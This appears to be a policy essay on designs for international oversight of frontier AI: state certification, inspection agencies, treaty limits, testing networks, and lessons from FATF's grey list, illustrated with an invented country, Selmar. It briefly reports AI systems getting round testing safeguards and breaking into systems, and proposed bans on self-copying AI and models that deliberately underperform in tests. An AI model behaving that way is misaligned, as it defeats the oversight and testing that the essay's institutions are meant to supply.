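- A company that trains large models would need one for itself, and would have to show that its systems are secure and that it has obeyed the rules before.
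- A data centre with more than, say, 1,000 advanced chips would need one too. Its operator would have to account for every chip it bought, protect models from theft, turn away unlicensed customers and report those training frontier models.

The figures are examples from 2023. A site with 1,000 H100s running at 40% of their top speed would take about a month to reach 10^24 calculations, so the first and third limits are fairly consistent with each other.

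The IAIO would then audit whether each state had put the standards into law and could enforce them. Trager and colleagues expect the audit to measure results, as the anti-money-laundering body does with a list of 11 outcomes, so a state could not pass just by copying another country's law.

States that passed would get a certificate and could trade freely in AI with one another. They would ban products that relied on AI from uncertified states, and could also stop sending those states chips and models. The IAIO could make both bans a condition of certification. Enforcing an agreement usually depends on governments being willing to punish a state that breaks it, and many would rather leave that to others. Under this condition, a government that did not enforce the bans would risk its own certificate. But if a very large market left the scheme, other states might follow.

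Some evidence supports tying the scheme to trade. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Hoffman and colleagues, which found that most treaties had failed to produce their intended effects, but that those enforced through trade or finance were the most likely to succeed.

### A small state with one large data centre

Selmar, an invented country, has no AI developer but hosts a data centre with 20,000 chips, which Larkspur rents to train its models. Selmar's parliament copies the three licences into law and assigns two officials to enforce them. Neither can read the operator's logs or tell whether a training run used the hardware that Larkspur declared. The auditors approve of the law but find that nobody can enforce it, so the IAIO refuses the certificate.

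Larkspur can no longer sell a model trained in Selmar to customers in certified states. A US certificate would not change this, because the import ban depends on where a model was trained. Larkspur would probably move its next training run elsewhere.

The ban on new chips would have less effect at first, because Selmar's data centre would keep its 20,000 chips. If they failed at the rate recorded at one American supercomputing centre, Selmar would lose only about 90 a year. The operator would need new customers, and the import ban would not deter criminal groups or companies that wanted a model only for their own use. Refusing the certificate could therefore leave the data centre with more dangerous customers than before. Selmar's hospitals might also suffer if certified states stopped exporting finished models.

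Regulators in leading AI states could start helping Selmar before the audit by sending experts to share what they know. Aviation offers a precedent. After a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, specialists from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there, and the country resolved a significant safety concern.

But training takes time, and Thailand needed a decade to regain its top American aviation rating. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest that the IAIO could also inspect companies directly for any state that asked. Its inspectors would check Selmar's data centre and report what they found, and Selmar would impose any penalty. This would save Selmar the cost of building a technical agency and keeping it up to date. If each site needed two week-long visits a year from a team of three, ten inspectors working 40 weeks a year could cover about 66 states with one site each.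 Testing models would take many more people.

Selmar would still have to give the inspectors a right of entry, and it would need an official who could fine the operator and courts that would uphold the fine. The service would not help if Selmar's government let the inspectors in but ignored their reports to protect its income from the data centre. The IAIO could address both problems by giving Selmar a temporary certificate as soon as the inspectors started work, and withdrawing it if Selmar failed to act on their findings. The temporary certificate would also shorten the period in which only customers outside the scheme would want Selmar's chips.

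A country like Kenya, with no frontier developer and few advanced chips, would have little to license. It might find the import ban harder to enforce, because a customs officer cannot tell whether a car's designers used a model trained in Selmar. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. The IAIO could help by publishing a list of models from certified states, so that Kenya could check what its banks and hospitals buy against it.

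A more serious difficulty is that the scheme assumes states with leading developers will regulate them first. That seemed likely in 2023, but the United States still has no comprehensive federal AI law. If honest auditors refused the United States a certificate, Kenya would have to ban most frontier models or lose its own certificate. Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group of states could begin before others join. It could start by auditing states that host compute. The United States already considers how well some of these states enforce export controls when it decides on chip licences, so it might find the audits useful. But the group would have little power over American developers until the United States joined.

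### An agency with its own inspectors

Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, has compared his proposed international body to the IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). An AI agency on that model would send its own inspectors to developers and data centres everywhere, without waiting for a state to ask. This would be easier for Selmar than certification, because it would only need to let the inspectors in and keep an accurate record of its chips.

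Countries with frontier developers would like it less, because inspectors might have to learn how a developer trained its model to judge whether it is safe, and they could pass those methods to a rival government. For this reason, Trager and colleagues would leave the most advanced companies to their home regulators. They also point out that under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the IAEA inspects only states without nuclear weapons. An AI agency that copied this division would inspect Selmar but not the United States or China, where most of the risk begins.

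The IAEA has some experience of keeping secrets. After the discovery of Iraq's hidden programme, it began using intelligence from member states. It limited who could see the material, made staff sign confidentiality agreements and punished leaks, and governments could brief the director general privately. Carnegie and Carson credit these precautions with persuading states to share more. Trager and colleagues think similar measures would help, but expect that leading states would still withhold some information that would benefit the public. An AI agency could begin with chip counts and customer records, which reveal little about how Larkspur trains a model.

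The IAEA can refer violations to the UN Security Council, but that process is slow and political, and the United States and China can each veto a resolution. An AI agency would do better to publish its findings and let each state decide whether to restrict trade, as aviation authorities do.

### Treaties that forbid or delay dangerous work

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require chips that inspectors could not check to be shut down, and would have a coalition led by the United States and China limit the scale of training. Selmar's two officials would need less skill to enforce this limit than to license models, because any training run above it would be illegal whether or not the model was safe. But Selmar could lose much of its income from the data centre, so it would have a strong reason to cheat unless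 other states compensated it.

Other campaigners want to ban particular abilities or behaviour. In September 2025, the Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025) urged governments to agree on limits, with strong enforcement in place, by the end of 2026. It did not say what the limits should be. More than 200 people signed, including ten Nobel laureates, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. Many of them had also signed an earlier statement that proposed specific limits, including bans on AI systems that copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks without human direction, and on systems that deliberately do badly in tests. These limits target the dangers more directly than a limit on computation, but they are harder to enforce because somebody has to test each model. Selmar could not do that and would depend on test results from abroad.

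The main obstacle is that the two countries whose consent matters most have not given it. Transformer wrote that the red lines campaign was unlikely to produce concrete rules, largely because of American opposition, and governments had not agreed on any by early December 2026. Supporters can reply that a serious accident might change minds quickly, and that governments would then need a text to work from. Writing one in advance takes little effort, but it does not help Kenya in the meantime.

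About 400 scientists from 34 countries made a more modest request on 13 October 2026, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). They want developers to keep frontier models disconnected from outside networks at first, under independent oversight. An international body would set standards for containing models that are good at hacking, and would keep and eventually publish a register of serious security incidents. These rules would apply to unreleased models, so they address the kind of failure that led to the Medicare breach. A country with a weak regulator could also read the register without inspecting anything.

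Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission had told Reuters a few days earlier that the EU's AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems. Even if she is right about Europe, Kenya cannot use the Commission's powers.

### A network instead of a single authority

Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, doubts that the world needs one central institution. He agrees that independent testing is essential, but thinks too few institutions can do it, so governments rely on AI companies for the evidence needed to regulate them. He would build up national and regional testing institutes first, then connect them.

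His model is the internet, which no single organisation runs. One group writes technical standards, regional registries coordinate the numbers that identify devices, and ICANN coordinates domain names and other identifiers. Security developed in a similar way. In 1988 a self-copying program called the Morris worm disrupted much of the internet, and the response was disorganised. A coordination centre opened in the United States, but other countries and companies set up their own response teams. In 1990 a forum called FIRST began to connect these teams so they could share what they knew.

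Komaitis wants common methods for testing AI, so that people elsewhere can reproduce a test developed in Singapore. Institutes would earn accreditation by showing they have the skill and security to handle frontier models, and would get controlled access to them. He does not expect every country to have a laboratory for frontier models, since local testers can focus on their own languages and public services.

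The comparison with the internet is weakest on access. Network operators had to cooperate because their customers wanted to reach one another, and a security team could examine its own machines. Larkspur can run its service without showing an unreleased model to an institute in Nairobi. Komaitis acknowledges that AI is far more concentrated than the internet. He says the internet offers a lesson in how to organise expertise, but that its specific bodies are not templates. His network could still work if governments made developers give testers from accredited institutes access to a model as a condition of selling it.

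The network and certification proposals overlap. Trager and colleagues stress that much of aviation's safety comes from national regulators, regional bodies and companies working together, not just from the central agency. They also mention ICANN as a possible model for the IAIO because it is a private non-profit created without a treaty. The proposals differ mainly over penalties. Certified states would cut off trade with a state that failed its audit, whereas a network would have no such penalty of its own.

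| Design | Who inspects | Who would probably pay | What Selmar must supply | If Selmar falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification | Selmar, or the IAIO at its request | Selmar for its regulator, and richer members or company fees for the IAIO | A licensing law and penalties | It loses chips and customers unless the IAIO inspects for it |
| Inspection agency | International inspectors | Member states, with rich ones paying most, as at the IAEA | Entry and accurate chip records | The agency reports it, and other states decide what to do |
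| Treaty limits | Treaty inspectors | The states that want the limits | The power to stop a training run | Other states may have to help it shut down the chips |
| Network | National and regional institutes | Each institute's government or donors | Trained staff and secure computers | It relies on another institute's tests |

Certification is the best way to deal with Selmar if the scheme includes inspection on request, because the IAIO can then supply the staff Selmar lacks and still punish a government that protects its data centre. Without those inspections, the scheme would punish Selmar for being poor. An inspection agency would be simpler for Selmar but harder for the United States and China to accept. A network needs the least agreement and can start with existing institutes, but a country with no institute gets little from it unless richer members lend it testers. A coalition could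 begin with a network and a small shared team of inspectors, then add certificates and trade penalties after testing its audits in a few willing states.

### What governments have asked for

On 21 September 2026, Støre and Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, launched a joint statement at the United Nations in New York. The full text is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The leaders warn that AI systems have recently got round testing safeguards and broken into real systems. They make three requests:

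- Companies should develop transparent safety procedures, including mandatory tests before release and independent evaluation. Qualified evaluators should get enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and "trusted evaluation".
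- UN members should build on existing arrangements and consider a new international body. It would write standards, "enable verification" and call governments together when models pass certain thresholds of ability.

Only the second request deals with weak regulators, but the leaders do not say where the expertise would come from or who would pay for it. They also ask companies for mandatory testing without asking governments to require it by law. The third request is compatible with any of the four designs, since "enable verification" could mean sending inspectors to Selmar or only agreeing on how Selmar should inspect. Someone also has to test the model and report that it has crossed a capability threshold before anyone can convene states over it.

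Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries signed the statement at its launch, according to the Finnish president's announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). The total includes two Finns and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. William Ruto of Kenya and Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa signed, as did leaders from Australia, Canada, Germany, Kazakhstan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The statement remained open to new signatories, and Komaitis wrote on 13 October that more than 30 countries had joined.

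The United States, China, Britain and France were absent from the launch, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The statement is not binding, creates no agency and specifies no thresholds. Ruto's signature gives Kenya no new power over Larkspur, though Kenyan officials can cite the statement when they ask other signatories for test results or training.

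Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks the leaders are pursuing the wrong solution. He says in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce existing laws, including those against computer break-ins, and to threaten executives with prison or their companies with fines in the billions. This would be faster than a global agreement and wouldn't conflict with one. But it would protect Kenya only when prosecutors in Brussels or Washington chose to act, so there is still a case for an international body.

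A narrower agreement followed in November, when Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security" with ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the promises. Kenya, which had not signed either, could still ask OpenAI and Anthropic whether they would also give early warnings to countries outside the agreement.

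### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created two bodies concerned with AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. They summarise existing research on AI's opportunities and risks each year, without telling governments what to do. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments and others discuss policy. The General Assembly scheduled the first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

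Neither can inspect a data centre, demand documents from a company or order a change to a model. Transformer compared the panel to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses science but does not regulate emissions. Trager and colleagues see such a body as an addition to certification, since its findings could help members set the minimum standards.

The panel released its first thematic brief on the day of the Finnish and Norwegian launch. The brief covered AI safety and the risk of losing human control, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed the launch and invited experts from frontier laboratories and safety institutes to engage with the panel, as Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) reported, though the experts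 can decline.

A regulator in Nairobi gets the same brief as one in Berlin, for free, and can use it to decide which dangers to ask a developer about. To learn whether Larkspur's next model poses any of those dangers, the regulator would still need Larkspur's cooperation or another country's test results.

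## What does coalition oversight cost the states it covers, and who decides?

The proposal to certify states' AI oversight borrows from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries created in 1989 to fight money laundering. FATF has about 40 members, most of them large or rich economies, but it and its regional partners check more than 200 jurisdictions against its rules. It publishes a "grey list" of jurisdictions with weak controls, which includes Kenya. The effects of being listed give some idea of what a failed AI audit might cost a country like Kenya.

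### How a country gets onto the grey list

A small team of legal, police and financial experts, mostly from other countries, visits and gives two sets of marks. According to Legal 500's *A Passing Grade With Homework* (2026), the first covers whether the country has the laws and powers that FATF recommends, and the second rates how well the system works in practice, from low to high on each of 11 outcomes. Canada's latest report has six "substantial" ratings, five "moderate" and no low ones. FATF's president said in October that 84% of these ratings are low in the least developed countries, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*.

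The country can dispute its ratings at the meeting that adopts the report. According to Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, a country with a bad result gets a year to fix its main faults, and if it doesn't fix enough of them, FATF works out an action plan with it and puts it on the grey list. A country that refuses to commit to a plan goes on the black list, which now consists of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar.

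FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) named 22 places in June. In October, FATF removed four and added none, which leaves 18.

The grey list carries no formal sanctions. National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* points out that American banks need not apply stricter checks to every customer linked to a listed country. But a bank may decide that the business is not worth the extra work and risk, and investors may put their money elsewhere because of the listing.

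### How much foreign money stays away

In a working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Kida and Paetzold used quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 to estimate the loss. Their main analysis covered 81 countries, of which FATF had listed 28. Because a global crisis or a weak currency could drive investors away at the same time as a listing, they started with 2,842 possible control variables, built from figures such as exchange rates, credit ratings and American interest rates.

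An ordinary regression cannot cope well with so many variables. They used a machine-learning method called lasso, which chooses the coefficients that make this total as small as possible:

average squared prediction error + λ × sum of the absolute sizes of the coefficients

The second term is a penalty for complexity. A larger λ pushes more coefficients to zero, so only the most useful variables remain. The estimate then took three steps:

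1. Use lasso to find the variables that best predict capital inflows.
2. Use lasso again to find those that best predict a grey-listing.
3. Run an ordinary regression of inflows on grey-listing, with every variable from either step as a control.

Without the second step, the researchers might have dropped a variable that barely helps predict inflows but is closely tied to listing, and mistaken its influence on inflows for an effect of the list.

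They found that inflows were lower by 7.6% of quarterly GDP (95% confidence interval 4.6% to 10.5%) from three quarters before the announcement to three quarters after it. If Selmar, the invented state with one large data centre, has a quarterly GDP of $10 billion, it would receive $760 million less in foreign investment and loans each quarter. Its output would not necessarily fall by that much.

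This estimate probably overstates the effect of the listing itself, because investors can read the critical evaluation report months before FATF lists the country, and the control variables do not measure how bad its regulators are. The result also depends on the period chosen. With only one quarter on each side of the announcement, the loss falls to 4.8% of GDP.

*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) tries to separate the effect of the listing from the effect of the bad news that precedes it. It estimates a loss of 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, or $130 million to $260 million for Selmar. Comparing flows just before and just after FATF published its decision showed a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. The losses were concentrated in emerging and developing economies. After a country left the list, only 40% to 70% of the lost inflows returned, perhaps because foreign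 banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended.

Older studies disagree more widely. Kida and Paetzold cite one that found listed countries received 7–10% fewer payments, and another that found little effect on 38 tax havens. Many poorer countries therefore do lose from being listed, but how much is uncertain.

### The complaint against FATF

None of the 18 jurisdictions on the list is itself a FATF member, although Kuwait belongs to a regional group that is. Members write the standards and make the final decision on each listing. By October 2025, Kenya, Jamaica and Nigeria were taking part in meetings as guests (FATF, 2025), which gives them a chance to argue but no share in the decision.

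Members can end up on the list too, as Greece, Argentina and Turkey have. Evaluators also visited the United States in March 2026. But a rich financial centre can handle much more dirty money than a poor country and still get better marks, because it has the staff to run a good system. Tom Keatinge of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank, wants higher standards for the centres that help illicit money move around the world, according to RUSI's *FATF Unveils New ‘Gray List’ Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries* (2024).

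FATF has accepted part of the complaint. FATF (2024) announced rules that give priority to its own members, high-income countries with more than two banks, and countries whose financial sectors exceed $10 billion. It leaves the least developed countries alone unless it finds that they pose a significant risk, in which case it can give them two years to improve instead of one. FATF expected this to halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists in the new round. In October 2026 it also agreed to tailor its assessments to low-capacity countries, so that they can start with the most important reforms (The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats*).

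Kenya gains little from the 2024 change because it is not one of the UN's least developed countries and its financial sector is well above $10 billion.

### Does listing bring reform?

FATF's defenders can point to countries that changed their laws to get off the list. In a 2019 study, the political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries became more likely to pass laws against terrorist financing that met FATF's standards. More than 70 jurisdictions appear in Kida and Paetzold's table of listings from 2000 to 2017, and all but Syria and Yemen later came off. The four countries that left the list in October 2026 had completed their action plans, and FATF's experts had visited to check.

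Many of these exits did not last. Going by the same table, 12 of the 18 places now on the list had been on it before and come off. Kenya, for example, was on it from February 2010 to June 2014. Some of these countries may have let their reforms lapse. Others may have faced a harder test the second time, since FATF began to put more weight on results in 2012–13. Kida and Paetzold note that a country could leave the list by changing its laws and return because it had not implemented them.

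Even lasting reform would not prove that less money was being laundered. Lagarda and Verastegui say their findings show pressure to comply, not a fall in crime. They also cite Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues, who argue that listing can trap developing countries in superficial compliance while imposing real economic costs.

Like FATF's grey list, an AI list would probably get states to pass laws, especially states that want foreign investment. Finding out whether those laws made developers more careful would require a separate test, such as an unannounced inspection. An AI body could also keep the penalty narrower than FATF does. Grey-listing may make loans more expensive for a Kenyan flower exporter who has nothing to do with money laundering. If a failed AI audit affected only chip shipments and sales of models trained in the country, it would harm fewer bystanders, although investors might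 still read more into the result than the auditors intended.

### Who writes the rules for AI?

In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) looked at which countries took part in the main international agreements on AI. They use "Global Majority" to mean economically marginalized countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania. They include India and China, so the group's members differ greatly in power.

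The Council of Europe's convention is the first binding treaty on AI. By Okolo and Raji's count, sixteen countries had signed it. As of July 2025, none of the signatories was from the Global Majority, although Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay had helped negotiate it. The OECD's AI principles have more support among Global Majority states. Four Latin American countries belong to the OECD, and five others, including Brazil and Egypt, have adopted the principles without being members. Most countries had a say only in UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which is not binding.

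Okolo and Raji object most to inviting countries to sign a text that others have already written. They want those countries to help decide what the text is about, which can change its content. For example, the African Union's 2024 AI strategy includes environmental harm, such as electronic waste and the water that data centres use, among its main groups of risks. It also covers threats to African knowledge and culture. The EU's AI Act sorts systems by how dangerous their uses are and has no separate category for either concern.

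The chapter is stronger on who took part than on how much difference their participation made. A list of signatories doesn't show who proposed a clause or who got one removed. The five Latin American negotiators may have won changes and still had domestic reasons not to sign.

Other texts do come from the Global Majority. At a summit in Rwanda in April 2025, 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed a declaration on AI linked to a proposed $60 billion fund. The declaration focuses on infrastructure and new companies, which many African governments consider more urgent than controls on frontier models.

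### Access or protection?

Some countries have understandable reasons to put access to AI first. Okolo and Raji cite figures showing that 37% of people in Africa use the internet, compared with 67% worldwide, and that almost half of all data centres are in the United States. A health minister with too few doctors may worry more about getting a useful model than about a laboratory in California losing control of one. Restrictions can also protect the countries that are already ahead. If a treaty capped the number of chips in each state at today's level, Kenya would stay far behind.

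Anthony Ohemeng-Boamah, who writes on African development, replies in a Mail & Guardian opinion article, *The case for United Nations leadership on AI*, that most countries in the Global South use frontier models without building them, but may suffer more than their share of the fraud, disinformation, cyberattacks and job losses. He wants compulsory incident reports, independent tests, money for regulators, and a formal voice for countries without a frontier developer. The article doesn't measure the harms. FATF's president offers some support on fraud, saying that AI already helps criminals impersonate people convincingly and that victims of organised scam compounds come from more than 100 jurisdictions.

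The two positions conflict less if a coalition considers who bears each restriction. Requiring Larkspur to send its test results to Nairobi puts almost no burden on Kenyan hospitals, but a ban on models from uncertified states could burden them heavily. Rules that host states had no part in writing can also burden them, as the American chip rule of November 2026 has burdened Malaysia. A coalition that wants African members should start with duties on developers and include access in the agreement, for instance by giving members' testers free use of the models they check.

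### Two groupings that states may join

The United States and China each lead efforts to bring other countries together on AI. Pax Silica is a US State Department initiative to protect the supply chains behind AI. On 15 November 2026, ten of its partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. American officials expected Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden to sign within days, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact as Washington rallies allies before Trump-Xi talks*. A News also lists the European Commission among the expected signatories.

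The signatories promised to protect technology that would give hostile actors a "meaningful military or intelligence advantage". They also agreed to protect the transport, energy, logistics and digital networks that AI depends on, and to rely less on a few suppliers. Working groups will cover subjects such as innovation policy, AI adoption and security. Many observers see the pact as an attempt to isolate China, although Korea JoongAng Daily quotes a source saying the text does not single China out.

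None of the reported commitments would subject a developer to a safety test or an inspection. The pact might still make model weights harder to steal if its members guarded data centres better. But a member could comply fully with the declaration while its own companies released unsafe models.

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. China presented it as a way to share the benefits of AI, help developing countries build their skills, and align national rules and technical standards. The proposal had no membership list or charter and did not provide for inspections of developers. Members would have to negotiate a charter that granted any inspection power, and China would have to accept inspections of its own companies.

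Joining either group would therefore not give Kenya a way to check Larkspur. It might bring chips, investment or training, but it might also make Kenya appear to take a side. Some states avoid choosing between security and oversight. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed the San Francisco Declaration two months after their leaders signed the September call for control of frontier models.

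### Sharing the votes

A coalition can give weaker states more control, but doing so usually makes the coalition slower or less strict. Suppose a coalition has 12 members, of which four pay most of the costs and eight mainly host data centres or use foreign models. Each member has an 80% chance of supporting any new rule, independently of the others.

| Rule for approval | Chance that a proposal passes |
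|---|---|
| More than half of all 12 members | 98% |
| More than half of the four and more than half of the eight | 77% |
| All 12 members | 7% |

Real negotiators rewrite a text until enough states accept it, so the last figure exaggerates how often consensus fails. It does show why bodies that need everyone's agreement tend to produce weak rules. Under the first rule, the eight could outvote the four, who might then stop paying. The second rule protects both sides but makes decisions moderately slower.

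The executive committee of the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund has seven members from developing countries and seven from other countries. If they cannot reach consensus, a decision needs a two-thirds majority that includes most members of each group. An AI coalition could set standards and budgets this way but let its inspectors choose which sites to visit, so that visits can still be unannounced.

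### Money, appeals and time

Voting rights mean less if the four rich members can withdraw their money whenever they lose a vote. They could commit funds for three years at a time, as donors to the ozone fund do. They could then not quickly cut off a badly run organisation, so they would reasonably want published accounts and an outside audit in return. Fees from developers could replace some of the money, but they would pose the same risk to independence as they do at national agencies funded by fees.

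Inspection on request, the remedy for states like Selmar that lack staff, would cost far less than the penalties it could prevent. If ten shared inspectors cost $200,000 each a year, including travel, the total would be $2 million. If a failed AI audit deterred investors a tenth as much as Lagarda and Verastegui's lowest estimate for grey-listing, Selmar alone would lose $13 million in a quarter. The drawback of sending inspectors first is that some penalties would come later.

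A state also needs someone to appeal to. Under FATF's procedure, a country can dispute its report, but the members who hear the dispute also decide the result. An AI body could use a separate panel, with some members from states that neither pay for the organisation nor host much compute. The panel would need a deadline. If an appeal took 90 days and suspended the penalty, Larkspur could finish a three-month training run in Selmar before the panel ruled. Restrictions on a run under way should therefore stay in force during the appeal, while a decision to withdraw Selmar's certificate could wait. Keeping the restrictions in force would sometimes stop a harmless project, and the coalition might have to compensate the operator.

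The panel must also be hard to disable. The appeals body of the World Trade Organization has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. An AI coalition could let panel members stay in office until their successors arrive, though a government that disliked their rulings would then face the same members for longer.

FATF's extra year for the least developed countries is a useful model for phasing in duties, but national income is a poor measure of AI risk. A coalition could give a state like Kenya several years to build up its staff, as long as the state has few chips. Selmar has 20,000 chips, so it should get the extra time only under the terms of the temporary certificate, with international inspectors working there from the first day. Otherwise, the delay could attract developers who want to avoid inspection.
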